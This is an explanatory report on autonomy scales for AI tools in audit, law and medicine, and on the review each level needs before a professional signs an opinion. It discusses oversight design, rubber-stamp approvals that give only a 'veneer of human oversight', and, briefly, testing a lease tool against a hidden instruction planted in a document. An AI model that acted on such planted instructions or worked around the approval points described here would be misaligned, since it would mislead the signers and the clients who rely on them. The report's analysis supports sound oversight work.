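# Levels of autonomy for AI tools in regulated professions, and the review each level requires before sign-off

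## Signed opinions and delegated work

A signed opinion is a conclusion that a licensed professional issues under their own name and that other people have a right to rely on. Examples include audit reports, legal opinions and radiology reports. The signer answers for the opinion to the client, to a regulator and occasionally to a court. AI tools now do part of the work behind many such opinions, and on some tasks they do most of it, so signers have to decide how much of that work to check before signing.

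### Who signs and who relies

Most people depend on signed opinions without ever reading one.

- An auditor signs a report on whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view of its finances. Shareholders rely on it, and so in practice do lenders.
- A solicitor signs a certificate of title, which states who owns a property and what leases and other burdens it carries. A bank lends money on the strength of it.
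- A radiologist signs a report on a scan, and the doctor who ordered the scan treats the patient accordingly.
- A structural engineer signs the calculations for a building. The contractor builds to them and the occupants trust the floor.
- An actuary signs an opinion that an insurer has set aside enough to pay its claims. The insurance regulator relies on it, on behalf of policyholders who have never heard of the actuary.
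- A valuer signs a figure for what a house or an office block is worth, and a mortgage lender uses it to decide how much to lend.

In the United Kingdom, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company's auditor to report to the company's members, who in most companies are the shareholders. When the auditor is a firm, one individual, the senior statutory auditor, must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf, even though dozens of people may have worked on the audit.

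Property lawyers spell out in unusual detail what it means to rely on an opinion. In NatWest Group's *Certificate of Title*, a form that a law firm signs for the bank before a loan, the firm accepts a duty of care to the bank and agrees that anyone who later takes over the bank's interest may rely on the certificate "as though an original addressee". A form from the Law Society of Ireland is narrower in that only an addressee may bring a claim under it. But the addressee may rely on the certificate's statements even if the underlying documents were in a data room it could have opened, and its own solicitors need not go through the list of title documents.

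The recipient of a signed opinion does not repeat the work, because the opinion is mainly meant to save them that effort. So if the signer has not checked a statement, quite possibly nobody has.

### Delegation before AI

Signers have never done all the work themselves. An audit partner does not count the stock in every warehouse. In Britain, a consultant (a senior hospital doctor) signs reports that trainees have drafted. Anyone who does part of the work for the signer is a delegate, and the signer has to decide how closely to check the delegate's work.

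Suppose a trainee joins a property team and starts summarising leases. For the first month, the partner checks every summary against the lease and finds a few slips early on, then none in the last fifty summaries. In the second month, the partner checks one summary in five, plus any lease with a large rent. By the end of the year, the partner reads mainly the leases the trainee asks about. Then a batch of Scottish leases arrives. The trainee has only worked under English law, so the partner goes back to reading everything.

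Medical educators have turned this habit into formal supervision scales. In most offices it stays informal, and it works tolerably well.

The partner is right to relax after fifty clean summaries, but only because of facts about trainees that go unstated. The trainee in December is the same person as the trainee in March, with more practice. Trainees who do not understand a clause will usually ask someone. They want to qualify, and carelessness could stop them. One trainee gets through perhaps a dozen leases a day, which limits the damage before somebody notices a mistake.

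### What changes when the delegate is an AI tool

Very little of that background carries over to software.

An AI tool holds no licence, so no professional body can suspend it or strike it off. The firm can stop using the tool and may have a claim against the vendor, but there is no second professional with duties of their own to share the blame. Regulators have been quick to reject the idea that the software could take the blame instead. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, repeated that "the human auditor is always accountable" when it published guidance on AI in March 2026, which it described as the first from any audit regulator. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), places that accountability on audit firms and the individuals they authorise to sign.

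A signer also cannot rely on the tool to signal when a task is beyond its abilities. The language models behind most of these tools sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for an error-ridden filing. Any review the firm did failed to catch the errors in time.

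Volume is another difference. In Legal Futures' *AI can interrogate your contracts* (2026), Catherine Carroll of the document-management company iManage says that reviewing all the leases in a client's property portfolio used to take several weeks, whereas a first-pass answer can now arrive in minutes. Reading everything is the natural way to check an unproven delegate's work, but here it would use up most of the time the tool saved.

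Carroll also illustrates how one error can spread. In one hypothetical case, a client's papers are filed under its registered name, a brand name, an abbreviation, its name before a takeover and the name of a foreign affiliate. A lawyer sees at once that these belong together, but an AI agent treats them as five unrelated parties and fails to link amendments to the contracts they amend. In another, a firm saves three successive versions of a document, each labelled "final", and the agent gives all three the same weight. These hypothetical cases don't show how often such errors happen, and Carroll's employer sells the sort of well-ordered repository that would prevent them. The mechanism is still plausible. A tool that mishandles one tenant's change of name will probably mishandle the next tenant's in the same way, possibly in every file.

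Repeated errors do have some advantages for the signer. A mistake that an AI tool makes in every file is easier to find than a tired trainee's slips, which turn up at random. Once someone has found the mistake, the firm can correct it everywhere in an afternoon.

A vendor may replace the model underlying a tool overnight without changing the product's name or interface. The firm then has months of experience with a system that no longer exists. The new version may be better, but nobody at the firm knows that yet, so a partner who had reduced checks to one summary in five no longer has grounds for doing so.

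### What AI tools do in professional firms in late 2026

Professionals have adopted AI tools quickly, though the measured rate depends on the survey question. For the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), researchers surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. Forty per cent said their organisation used generative AI, which is software that creates text or other content on request, up from 22% a year earlier. Best Lawyers, which publishes law firm rankings, asked US firms whether they had fully implemented such tools across several practice areas. According to Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers said yes in the November 2026 report, up from 11%. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the figure rose from 23% to 56%.

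Professionals seem to be adopting AI faster than their employers. More than half of those in the Thomson Reuters survey used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, while a smaller share reported any use by their organisation. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports similar results from a survey by the legal software company 8am. It says 46% of law firms had implemented general-purpose AI tools and 34% had implemented tools built for legal work, and it describes firms as moving more slowly than the lawyers in them. So some of the AI work behind signed opinions probably comes from tools that the firm neither chose nor tested. The overall pattern is clear enough, but the exact percentages are less reliable because Thomson Reuters and 8am both sell software to lawyers and all the figures are self-reported.

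The Thomson Reuters respondents who used generative AI in legal work named research as a use most often (80%), followed by reviewing documents (74%) and summarising them (73%). Fewer used it to draft briefs and memos (59%) or contracts (49%). In tax and accounting, 69% used it for tax research and 53% for preparing returns. Firms would once have given most of this work to junior staff.

King's College London interviewed senior managers and partners at 11 professional firms. Solon and McBurney, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, report that many interviewees followed a "20-60-20 rule", in which people do the first 20% of a task (framing the problem and writing the instructions), AI does the middle 60%, and people do the last 20% (judging the result). The interviewees could be expected to call human judgement indispensable because their firms charge for it, though they may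 still be right. They also said that partners now give AI the tasks juniors used to learn on, so the people who will sign opinions in fifteen years will need another way to learn.

The 20-60-20 rule already looks dated beside a trial that KPMG announced in November 2026. The firm used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step, for an entire audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies on the London stock market. Its ordinary auditors did a conventional audit of the same company at the same time. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that more than 100 agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Proposing next steps belongs to the first fifth of the job, and drafting findings belongs partly to the last. The team that built and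 operated the system in four months included two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) adds that staff still had to tell the agents what to do, check the work throughout and sign off the results. At one point an auditor stepped in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

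Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the agents' audit agreed with the normal audit "in most cases" and went deeper in some. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) reports an interview in which she also said that auditors who used to test a sample of a client's data can now test all of it. KPMG is describing its own trial, which covered one client and ran alongside a full human audit. The phrase "in most cases" leaves unclear how many exceptions there were and whether any of them would have changed the audit opinion. Umesh reports that KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use with clients. Burnet does not believe that AI will ever run an audit.

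Deloitte also added a network of agents to its global audit platform in June 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *Deloitte adds unified agentic AI layer to Omnia audit platform*). But agents remain much rarer than ordinary generative AI. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 15% of respondents said their organisation used agents, and another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it. One American lawyer told the surveyors that agents remove oversight "a step too far". This lawyer was happy to prompt a tool and review its output, but much less happy for a machine to act on a lawyer's behalf without that review.

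A review here is a person's check of a tool's final output. Firms differ a good deal in how far they have settled who should do one and when. Blake cites Best Lawyers figures in which 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers have clear policies for using AI on client matters, but only 26% of solo practitioners do. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) cites a LexisNexis survey in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms in the UK described themselves as completely dependent on AI to do their work. It is hard to know how literally they meant this, but a lawyer who does depend completely on AI would be a poor choice to review its output.

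### A sale with 2,000 leases

To compare the options, suppose a company is selling a portfolio of commercial property with 2,000 leases. The buyer and the bank financing the purchase want a signed opinion on how long the leases run, what rent they bring in, and whether any contain unexpected, unfavorable terms. A law firm has to supply the opinion, and one of its partners will sign it.

Opinions of this kind are routine. According to the Law Society's *Member Talk*, the City of London Law Society's certificate of title is among the documents that property lawyers use most, usually for lending and less often for purchases. Warren Gordon explains in the *Law Society Gazette* that the society wrote a standard form to reduce haggling over the wording. NatWest's certificate has a space for the number of lease analysis forms attached, which would be 2,000 in this sale.

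Reading all 2,000 leases at half an hour each takes 1,000 hours. Eight trainees could do it in a little over three weeks, with 250 leases each. If one of them misunderstood how a certain type of rent review works, the mistake could affect up to 250 summaries, and one of the other seven might well spot it.

The firm also has an AI tool that can extract the dates and rents from each lease and flag unusual clauses, such as a tenant's right to leave early or to buy the building. It can also draft the opinion. If the tool made the same mistake about rent reviews, it could affect all 2,000 leases.

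Errors in the three tasks would look different to the partner. Anyone can check a rent in a table against the lease in a minute. If the tool fails to flag a clause, the table has no entry to check, and somebody would have to open the lease to find the clause. A draft opinion may have every fact right and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The firm can also choose how much of the work to give the tool. It could have the tool fill in the table of dates and rents and leave the rest to the trainees, or let it run from the first lease to the finished draft, so that the partner sees nothing until the opinion is ready to sign. The software would be the same in both cases, but the partner would be signing on very different grounds. The firm therefore has to decide how freely the tool may work and make decisions before a person reviews its work, and what somebody must check before the partner signs.

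## What a level of autonomy measures

A level of autonomy describes how much a tool does and decides without a person directing or approving it. The partner in the lease sale chooses between levels when deciding how much of the work to give the tool. Several scales of autonomy exist, and they grade different things. This is easy to miss because many have five steps and use similar words.

### A ten-step scale for undersea machines

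Engineers still cite a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up in 1978. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with underwater machines that an operator directs from the surface. Signals travel slowly through water, so the operator could not steer every movement and had to leave some decisions to the computer.

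At step 1, the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. The computer lists options at step 2, recommends one at step 3, and at step 4 selects an action that the person may or may not take. At step 5 it acts if the person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From step 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It always reports what it did at step 7, reports only when the person asks at step 8, and decides whether to report at step 9. At step 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

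The scale ranks ways for a person and a computer to share a single decision. For a signer, the biggest change comes between steps 5 and 6, because a tool at step 6 goes ahead even if the partner is on holiday, while a tool at step 5 waits. Steps 7 to 9 differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. So even this early scale combines the computer's freedom to act with the person's knowledge of its actions.

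### Autonomy, capability, permission and agency

Several later schemes borrow a newer definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without involving the user. On this view, autonomy is a design decision and differs from three other properties of a tool.

- Capability is how well the tool can do the job, for instance how many unusual clauses it finds and how many it misses.
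- Permission is the level at which the firm lets the tool work, which may be lower than the tool could manage.
- Agency is what the tool is able to change in the world. One lease tool can only read documents, while another can also email the seller's solicitors and file forms at the Land Registry.

Capability, agency and autonomy vary separately. A very capable tool has low autonomy if it must consult a lawyer before every step, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a narrow job. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy because it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

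In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) instead treat autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Under this definition, adding an approval step does not reduce a tool's autonomy, just as a speed limit does not reduce a car's top speed. A vendor that calls its product fully autonomous may mean only that it has this capacity. The design definition is more useful to a signer because a law firm can usually change how it sets up a tool but can do little about the tool's capacity.

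Feng and colleagues' definition needs one adjustment for signed opinions. Their "user" is whoever issues the initial request, and that may be another AI agent. A system as large as the one in KPMG's trial audit could contain dozens of agents that wait for orders from a coordinating agent. Each would count as low-autonomy, even if no person were involved. A signer needs to know how much a person was involved, so the firm should grade the system as a whole.

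### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels by giving the same agent, with the same model and tools, the same research request at each one. As an example here, suppose the lease tool's task is to find every break clause, a clause that lets the tenant or landlord end the lease early.

- Level 1, operator: A trainee opens each lease and asks the tool to find or explain a clause. The tool may suggest where to look next, but the trainee plans the work and the tool does nothing until the trainee tells it to.
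- Level 2, collaborator: The trainee and the tool agree a plan and divide the leases. The tool might take the standard forms and the trainee the heavily amended ones. Both write in the same table, and the trainee can correct the tool's entries or take over its share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: The tool plans and carries out the search and consults the partner along the way. It might ask whether to include a right to leave that arises only if the building burns down. The partner can answer, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly.
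- Level 4, approver: The tool settles most questions itself. It stops when it cannot continue, perhaps because it needs a password, or when it reaches an action that requires approval, such as adding the finished list to the draft opinion.
- Level 5, observer: The tool runs from the request to the finished list without stopping. The partner can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

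Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse, because the tool contacts the partner at both. At level 3, the tool prompts the partner to decide how to treat the fire clauses. At level 4, it has already excluded them, and the partner may only be able to confirm the result.

Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work in which accountability matters, and level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. An opinion on 2,000 leases fits both descriptions, because it contains thousands of small decisions and a bank will rely on the result to make a loan.

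The levels describe oversight, meaning the checks and decisions a person makes while the tool is working. They don't cover what happens afterwards, so a level doesn't determine how much review is needed before signing. The partner could run the tool at level 5 and then read all 2,000 leases before signing, or work with it at level 2 and check nothing further.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning a level. An evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If the agent fails, the evaluator adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on down the scale until it passes. An outside body could use the results to issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model or tools.

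This test makes the autonomy score depend on capability again. An agent that never stops to ask but gets a third of the break clauses wrong would fail the first round and could not score 5, even though it is as autonomous as an agent can be under Feng and colleagues' own definition.

### Holding a tool below what it can do

ExxonMobil wanted a scale to help its staff decide what to let AI systems do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each system two grades in *Separating Capability from Permission*. The first (C1 to C5) describes what the system can do, and the second, the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5), describes what the organisation lets it do.

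| Level | Shorthand | What the organisation allows |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | The tool does one limited task each time a person calls it. |
| A2 | Instructions on | The tool analyses and recommends. People take every action. |
| A3 | Eyes on | The tool carries out multi-step work under supervision. People approve its actions, or can reverse them or limit the damage. |
| A4 | Mind on | People set the goal and the limits in advance and deal with exceptions. They do not approve individual actions. |
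| A5 | Mind off | People set policies. The tool makes and carries out decisions within them. |

A system's capability grade limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. The organisation then assesses whether the risk at a given level is acceptable and chooses a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs below the highest level of autonomy each is capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it, so the company runs it at A3. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company restricts it to A2, where it only advises. The engineers cannot easily check its conclusions against an independent source,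 and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well.

Like the lease tool, the second system requires a qualified person to interpret its output and answer for the consequences. Zheng and colleagues leave a fuller evaluation of the scheme to future work, so the two cases show how ExxonMobil made its choices but not whether they were good.

The numbers on this scale do not match those of Feng and colleagues. At their level 4, the agent stops for approval before consequential actions, whereas at A4 nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones. A law firm that asked a vendor for "a level 4 tool" could get either arrangement. Medicine has another scheme, which sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes according to what its output contains. A contract or policy that mentions a level should therefore also name the scale.

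### What the tool can change

The ExxonMobil scheme includes reversibility in a single permission grade. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses two axes: an autonomy axis adapted from Feng and colleagues, and a separate agency axis with five levels. The paper comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and covers regulated settings, with examples from public administration.

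At agency level 1, an AI tool works only with the text that someone gives it. At level 2 it can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks whether the dates in a lease conflict. At level 3 it can read outside sources, such as the Land Registry's records, but cannot alter them. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft to the client's file. At level 5 it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or submitting a final document.

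Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. The partner's approval makes it legitimate to send the certificate to the bank, but the certificate is still just as hard to take back.

Safin and Balta argue that the two axes, autonomy and how much the tool can change, constrain each other. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the tool should be able to change less. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal page can reasonably run alone. An agent that can update official records may also be acceptable if an official triggers every step. An agent that completes a whole procurement filing while nobody signs off the individual actions is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta draw this trade-off as a set of curves, which they describe as a sketch with no formal relationship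 behind it.

A firm can adjust either a tool's autonomy or its agency. To lower autonomy, it can add a control point, a fixed moment at which the tool must stop for a person, however high its confidence. It can also rely on escalation, in which the tool hands over any case it flags as too uncertain or outside its scope. Escalation depends on the tool detecting such cases. To lower agency, the firm can remove the tool's access to a system or have the tool prepare changes for somebody else to make.

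Low agency is less reassuring for signed opinions than for public records. A tool that reads the leases it receives and drafts a paragraph is at agency level 1, the bottom of the scale. Once the partner signs that paragraph, a bank may rely on it to lend tens of millions of pounds. At A2, Zheng and colleagues warn that advice can indirectly make human decisions worse. In professional work, most of the harm from a tool is likely to come from other people relying on its words.

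### Writing the limits down

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) use a finer level of detail, setting permissions for each action. They criticize developers for leaving decisions about an agent's authority implicit in prompts and technical settings instead of stating them in the system's requirements. They propose two documents to make these decisions explicit.

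The first document records why the job needs an agent. Extracting dates and rents from leases might not need one, because the steps are much the same every time and a simpler program could follow them. The second document is a delegation policy, which separates the actions the agent may take alone from those it may only propose and those it may never take, whatever instructions it receives.

The main example is a group of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital. The agents may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists without asking anyone. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. They must never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders. Under the policy, the agents must also stop in specified situations, such as when information has been missing from the chart for two hours.

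Rules this specific are easy to test. A tester can try to make the agents sign an order, or create a conflict between two agents and check that it reaches a clinician. The law firm could similarly give its lease tool a lease with missing pages to see whether the tool stops, or a lease with a hidden instruction to ignore the next clause. Arora and colleagues propose repeating such tests whenever the underlying model changes, which would help when a vendor replaces a model overnight.

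The tests can show whether a tool stays within its limits, but not whether the firm set sensible limits. The proposal also has little evidence behind it. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet validated it on working systems.

### The scale reaches a regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and financial advisers in the UK. Its board commissioned a review of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) draws on 140 written submissions and organises its findings around an "autonomy spectrum", which Mills credits to Feng and colleagues.

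Mills keeps the five roles and gives each a consumer example. An operator has AI summarise the terms of a product, and a collaborator works with AI to compare savings accounts. A consultant tells the AI their preferences while it builds a plan for switching provider. An approver authorises a transfer that the AI has prepared. An observer monitors a log of what the AI has done within limits agreed in advance.

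The definitions changed slightly between the original scale and the review. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off switch, whereas Mills expects observers inside firms to step in when a system goes outside its agreed limits. The review is also inconsistent about the consultant role. In its main chapter, the AI leads and the person gives guidance, as in the original scale, but in its executive summary the AI recommends and the person decides, which gives the person considerably more control. So two firms could both cite the review for "level 3" and set up quite different arrangements.

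Mills uses the spectrum mainly to show how the risks change. With a human operator, the main questions are how accurate the output is and how far to rely on it. With an approver, much depends on how well the firm has set permissions in advance. With an observer, it becomes harder to establish who consented to a decision, who is accountable for it and how a customer can get redress. Mills does not predict that every service will reach the top of the scale, and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to fit the current regulatory framework. He is similarly cautious about the regulator's own software. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the review would have the FCA develop its AI to the consultant and approver levels but not to observer.

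The review makes recommendations to the FCA and does not bind anyone. The FCA set out its own expectations in November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that regulated firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls those risks require. The controls must work in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the system.

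This goes further than the review, because a firm now needs to be able to tell the regulator, when asked, how autonomous its systems are. A level from a named scale would be part of that answer, but would not cover the risks or the controls. According to Albu, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that not only provide information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, which is a concern about agency as much as autonomy.

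The FCA has also published *AI in financial services* (2026), which first appeared in October and collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and AI testing programmes. At the end of November the regulator said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). None of this governs how a solicitor signs a certificate of title or an auditor signs an audit report. But a bank that has to explain the autonomy of its own systems may well start asking the law firms whose certificates it relies on to explain theirs.

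### Hard cases for a single ladder

Suppose the lease tool also renames files and deletes duplicate scans without asking anyone. It is at level 5 for that task, above a tool that drafts the entire opinion and waits for approval. The higher level does not mean that the file names need more attention than the opinion.

The ExxonMobil scheme has trouble with simple tools for a different reason. It limits the least capable systems to A1, where they act only when a person calls them. But some very simple systems, such as fuel injector pumps, have to run alone because they work too fast for human oversight (Manheim and Homewood, 2025, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*). Engineers control the pumps by setting strict limits in advance, which is possible because the pumps do so little.

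A decision that looks small can cause harm. For example, a tool that removes duplicates may keep the wrong "final" version of a lease, and every later step would then use terms that no longer apply. To judge whether a decision is trivial, the firm has to look at what later work depends on it.

Now suppose the tool only recommends which clauses to report, and the partner accepts every recommendation. The firm has placed the tool at A2, but in practice its recommendations determine what the bank will read. Feng and colleagues list rubber stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky poses a similar risk to one that needs no approval.

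A partner who accepts everything the tool produces may have stopped paying attention, or may be careful and have an excellent tool. The level of autonomy and the acceptance rate are the same in both cases.

Most tools will also work at several levels at once. The firm might let the lease tool record rents without interruption at level 5, have it ask about strange clauses at level 3, and use it only for suggestions at level 1 while a lawyer writes the opinion. The partner can't tell from the average, 3, how the tool is used for the rents or the opinion. Sheridan later moved away from a single scale. In 2000, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, he proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

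Grading tasks separately can still hide how one task affects another. If the tool alone decides which leases contain unusual clauses, the lawyer may write every word of the opinion and still see only the leases the tool selected. Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they graded capability. Each agent in their drilling-data system was at C3, but the whole system was at C4 because the agents together could find a gap, diagnose its cause and repair it. A firm should therefore assign a level to each task and then consider the tasks' combined effect.

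### Whether a level says anything about human control

Critics also object that levels describe the machine and indicate little about how well people control it. Manheim and Homewood report that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed several such criticisms in 2024 and agreed with them. The criticisms concern people's loss of situational awareness, changes in context, and trust.

Manheim and Homewood think levels of autonomy rest on a simplified version of a model by the military strategist John Boyd, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts in a loop. The levels grade who decides and who acts, but the failures mostly come earlier, at the "orient" stage, when a person has to make sense of the situation.

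If the tool gives the partner a list of 140 break clauses and the partner approves it, the firm has followed the level 4 procedure exactly. But the approval is worth very little if the partner does not know that the tool ignores handwritten amendments. Manheim and Homewood describe some arrangements of this kind as "a veneer of human oversight", in which a person ticks a box in a process that was never designed to use their judgement.

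Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, which only partly answers the objection. "Approver" describes an opportunity that the design gives a person, who may lack the time or knowledge to use it.

The objection is sound, but levels are still useful. A clearly defined level establishes who must act and when, so an investigator can examine the quality of the control. If the firm's policy requires the tool to stop for a partner's approval before it drops any clause from the report, the investigator can look for the approval, see what information the partner had and check how long the decision took. If the policy requires only "a human in the loop", the investigator has much less to check.

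Manheim and Homewood similarly want an organisation to state the method of supervision, its goals and how the system achieves them, however the organisation classifies its arrangement. They accept that a person in the loop can provide effective control, as long as the designers plan for it and can make a substantive argument that it works.

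## Assistive, augmentative and autonomous software in medicine

American medicine takes the terms assistive, augmentative and autonomous software from its billing system. Doctors and hospitals in the United States report their services to insurers using codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Appendix S of CPT divides clinical software into these three classes according to how much the software does.

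### A vocabulary for billing

The AMA counts more than 11,000 codes in the code set. A company that wants a new one applies to the CPT Editorial Panel. Most AI services start with a temporary code, which lets insurers and researchers collect data on how doctors use the service and how patients fare. A permanent code requires stronger evidence, including published studies of safety and effectiveness. Applicants use Appendix S to describe their service, and panel members use it to judge the application.

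The panel first considered the scheme in 2021, when the code set had only one code for an AI service. The scheme appeared in print in 2022. The panel has since accepted 43 codes for AI services, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

Billing rules need to distinguish between assistive, augmentative and autonomous software because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors largely for their own work. The law firm WSGR points out that a fully autonomous service might involve almost no physician work, and so earn very little under Medicare's usual formula. For automated analysis of retinal photographs, Medicare worked around this by treating the software as one of a practice's running costs. In July 2026 it proposed a separate payment category for clinical software.

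A CPT code does not license medical software. The Food and Drug Administration clears such software for sale. Hall (2026) notes in *The Reading Room Podcast* that the agency has cleared hundreds of radiology algorithms, but only a few have permanent codes. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* states that a code does not imply approval or endorsement of a service and does not guarantee payment. Permission for software to act without a doctor must come from another source, as in Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals.

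The classes also do not set a standard of care. The AMA hopes they will help doctors understand how much oversight an algorithm needs, but Appendix S does not specify an acceptable error rate or how carefully to check a result. If a doctor accepts a wrong result from an autonomous tool, the class does not determine whether the doctor was negligent.

### The three definitions

The panel revised the appendix in May 2026, and the new wording takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier version, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), classified services by whether "the machine" detected, analysed or interpreted data. Applicants and reviewers had trouble telling detection from analysis. The revised version, the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, classifies software by its output and how that output is used in patient care.

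A "derived parameter" is any output that is a quantity or a category, such as an index, a score or a classification.

- **Assistive** software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter, interpreting the data or drawing a conclusion. It might circle spots on the scan that could be nodules, which are small lumps in the lung. A physician must interpret the output and write the report.
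- **Augmentative** software produces a quantity or category that differs in kind from the input. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough, and the output must not include an independent interpretation. The software might give each nodule a score for its risk of being cancer. A physician then uses the score in deciding what to do.
- **Autonomous** software derives parameters and independently generates a clinically meaningful interpretation, without a physician's involvement along the way. It should establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend a specific course of action, and it may also start that action. It might diagnose cancer and recommend surgery. The physician's part depends on the level of autonomy within the class.

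The appendix extends the physician's role to other qualified health care professionals.

Augmentative software must also be backed by evidence. If doctors already use an equivalent measure, the developer should show that the software's output matches it. If the measure is new, the developer should show that it affects how doctors manage patients.

In the appendix, "automatically" refers only to how the algorithm gets from input to output. A tool that writes a diagnosis by itself therefore counts as autonomous, even if a radiologist checks every diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

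The revision also dropped a requirement for augmentative software. The earlier wording required a physician to interpret the output and write a report, as for assistive software. Under the new wording, a physician may or may not need to interact with the software while it runs, and existing codes usually cover the physician's later use of the result, for example in a consultation or in planning an operation. An individual code can still require more, so a hospital needs to read the code as well as the class to find out what the physician has to do. For example, AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, quotes a code for an augmentative assessment of cardiac risk whose description includes a physician's interpretation and report.

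### When the software recommends, and when it acts

The autonomous class has three levels. The revision kept them but changed the wording, in places substantially.

| Level | Earlier wording | Revised wording | Physician's work after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The software offers options for diagnosis or treatment. A physician can contest them and must act to carry them out. | The software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment. | Use judgement to accept or reject the recommendation. |
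| II | The software initiates options, with an alert or a chance to override. A physician may have to act to carry them out. | The software recommends treatment and allows a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action. | Notice the impending action and stop it if it is wrong. |
| III | The software initiates treatment. A physician must take the initiative to contest it. | The software initiates treatment automatically, and the treatment continues unless a physician intervenes. | Oversee the treatment, review how well it is working and intervene when necessary. |

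Insulin dosing shows how Levels I, II and III differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *New CPT codes added for AI, virtual reality* lists two codes for software that adjusts insulin doses. Suppose such a program reads a patient's blood sugar and calculates that the evening dose should rise by two units. At Level I, the dose stays the same until a doctor accepts the change. At Level II, the program alerts the doctor and raises the dose after an hour unless the doctor stops it. At Level III, it raises the dose at once and keeps adjusting it, and the doctor reviews the results at the end of the week.

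If the doctor is asleep, a change proposed by the software is not made at Level I, even if the patient needs it, but is made at Level II, even if it is wrong. Sheridan and Verplank's undersea scale has the same difference between steps 5 and 6, where the computer stops waiting for approval.

Level I used to cover software that offers "options". It now covers software that recommends something definitive or specific, so a program that lists five possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider no longer clearly fits.

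The new Level II is vaguer than the old one about who takes the action. Under the old wording, the software initiated something. Under the new wording, it makes a recommendation, and the text refers to an "impending action" without specifying who or what is about to take it. The appendix also doesn't define how long a "reasonable opportunity" is, and ten minutes might be plenty for a nurse at the bedside but useless to a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

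Level III now requires physician oversight, typically over several interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals. The earlier wording only required physicians to take the initiative to object. Much of this oversight is retrospective review, done after the software's output has taken effect. Retrospective review suits insulin dosing because blood sugar readings soon reveal a bad dose, and the next dose can make up for some errors.

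### Three products

The definitions suggest asking first whether the software derives a parameter, then whether it draws a conclusion, and finally who has to act before anything happens to the patient.

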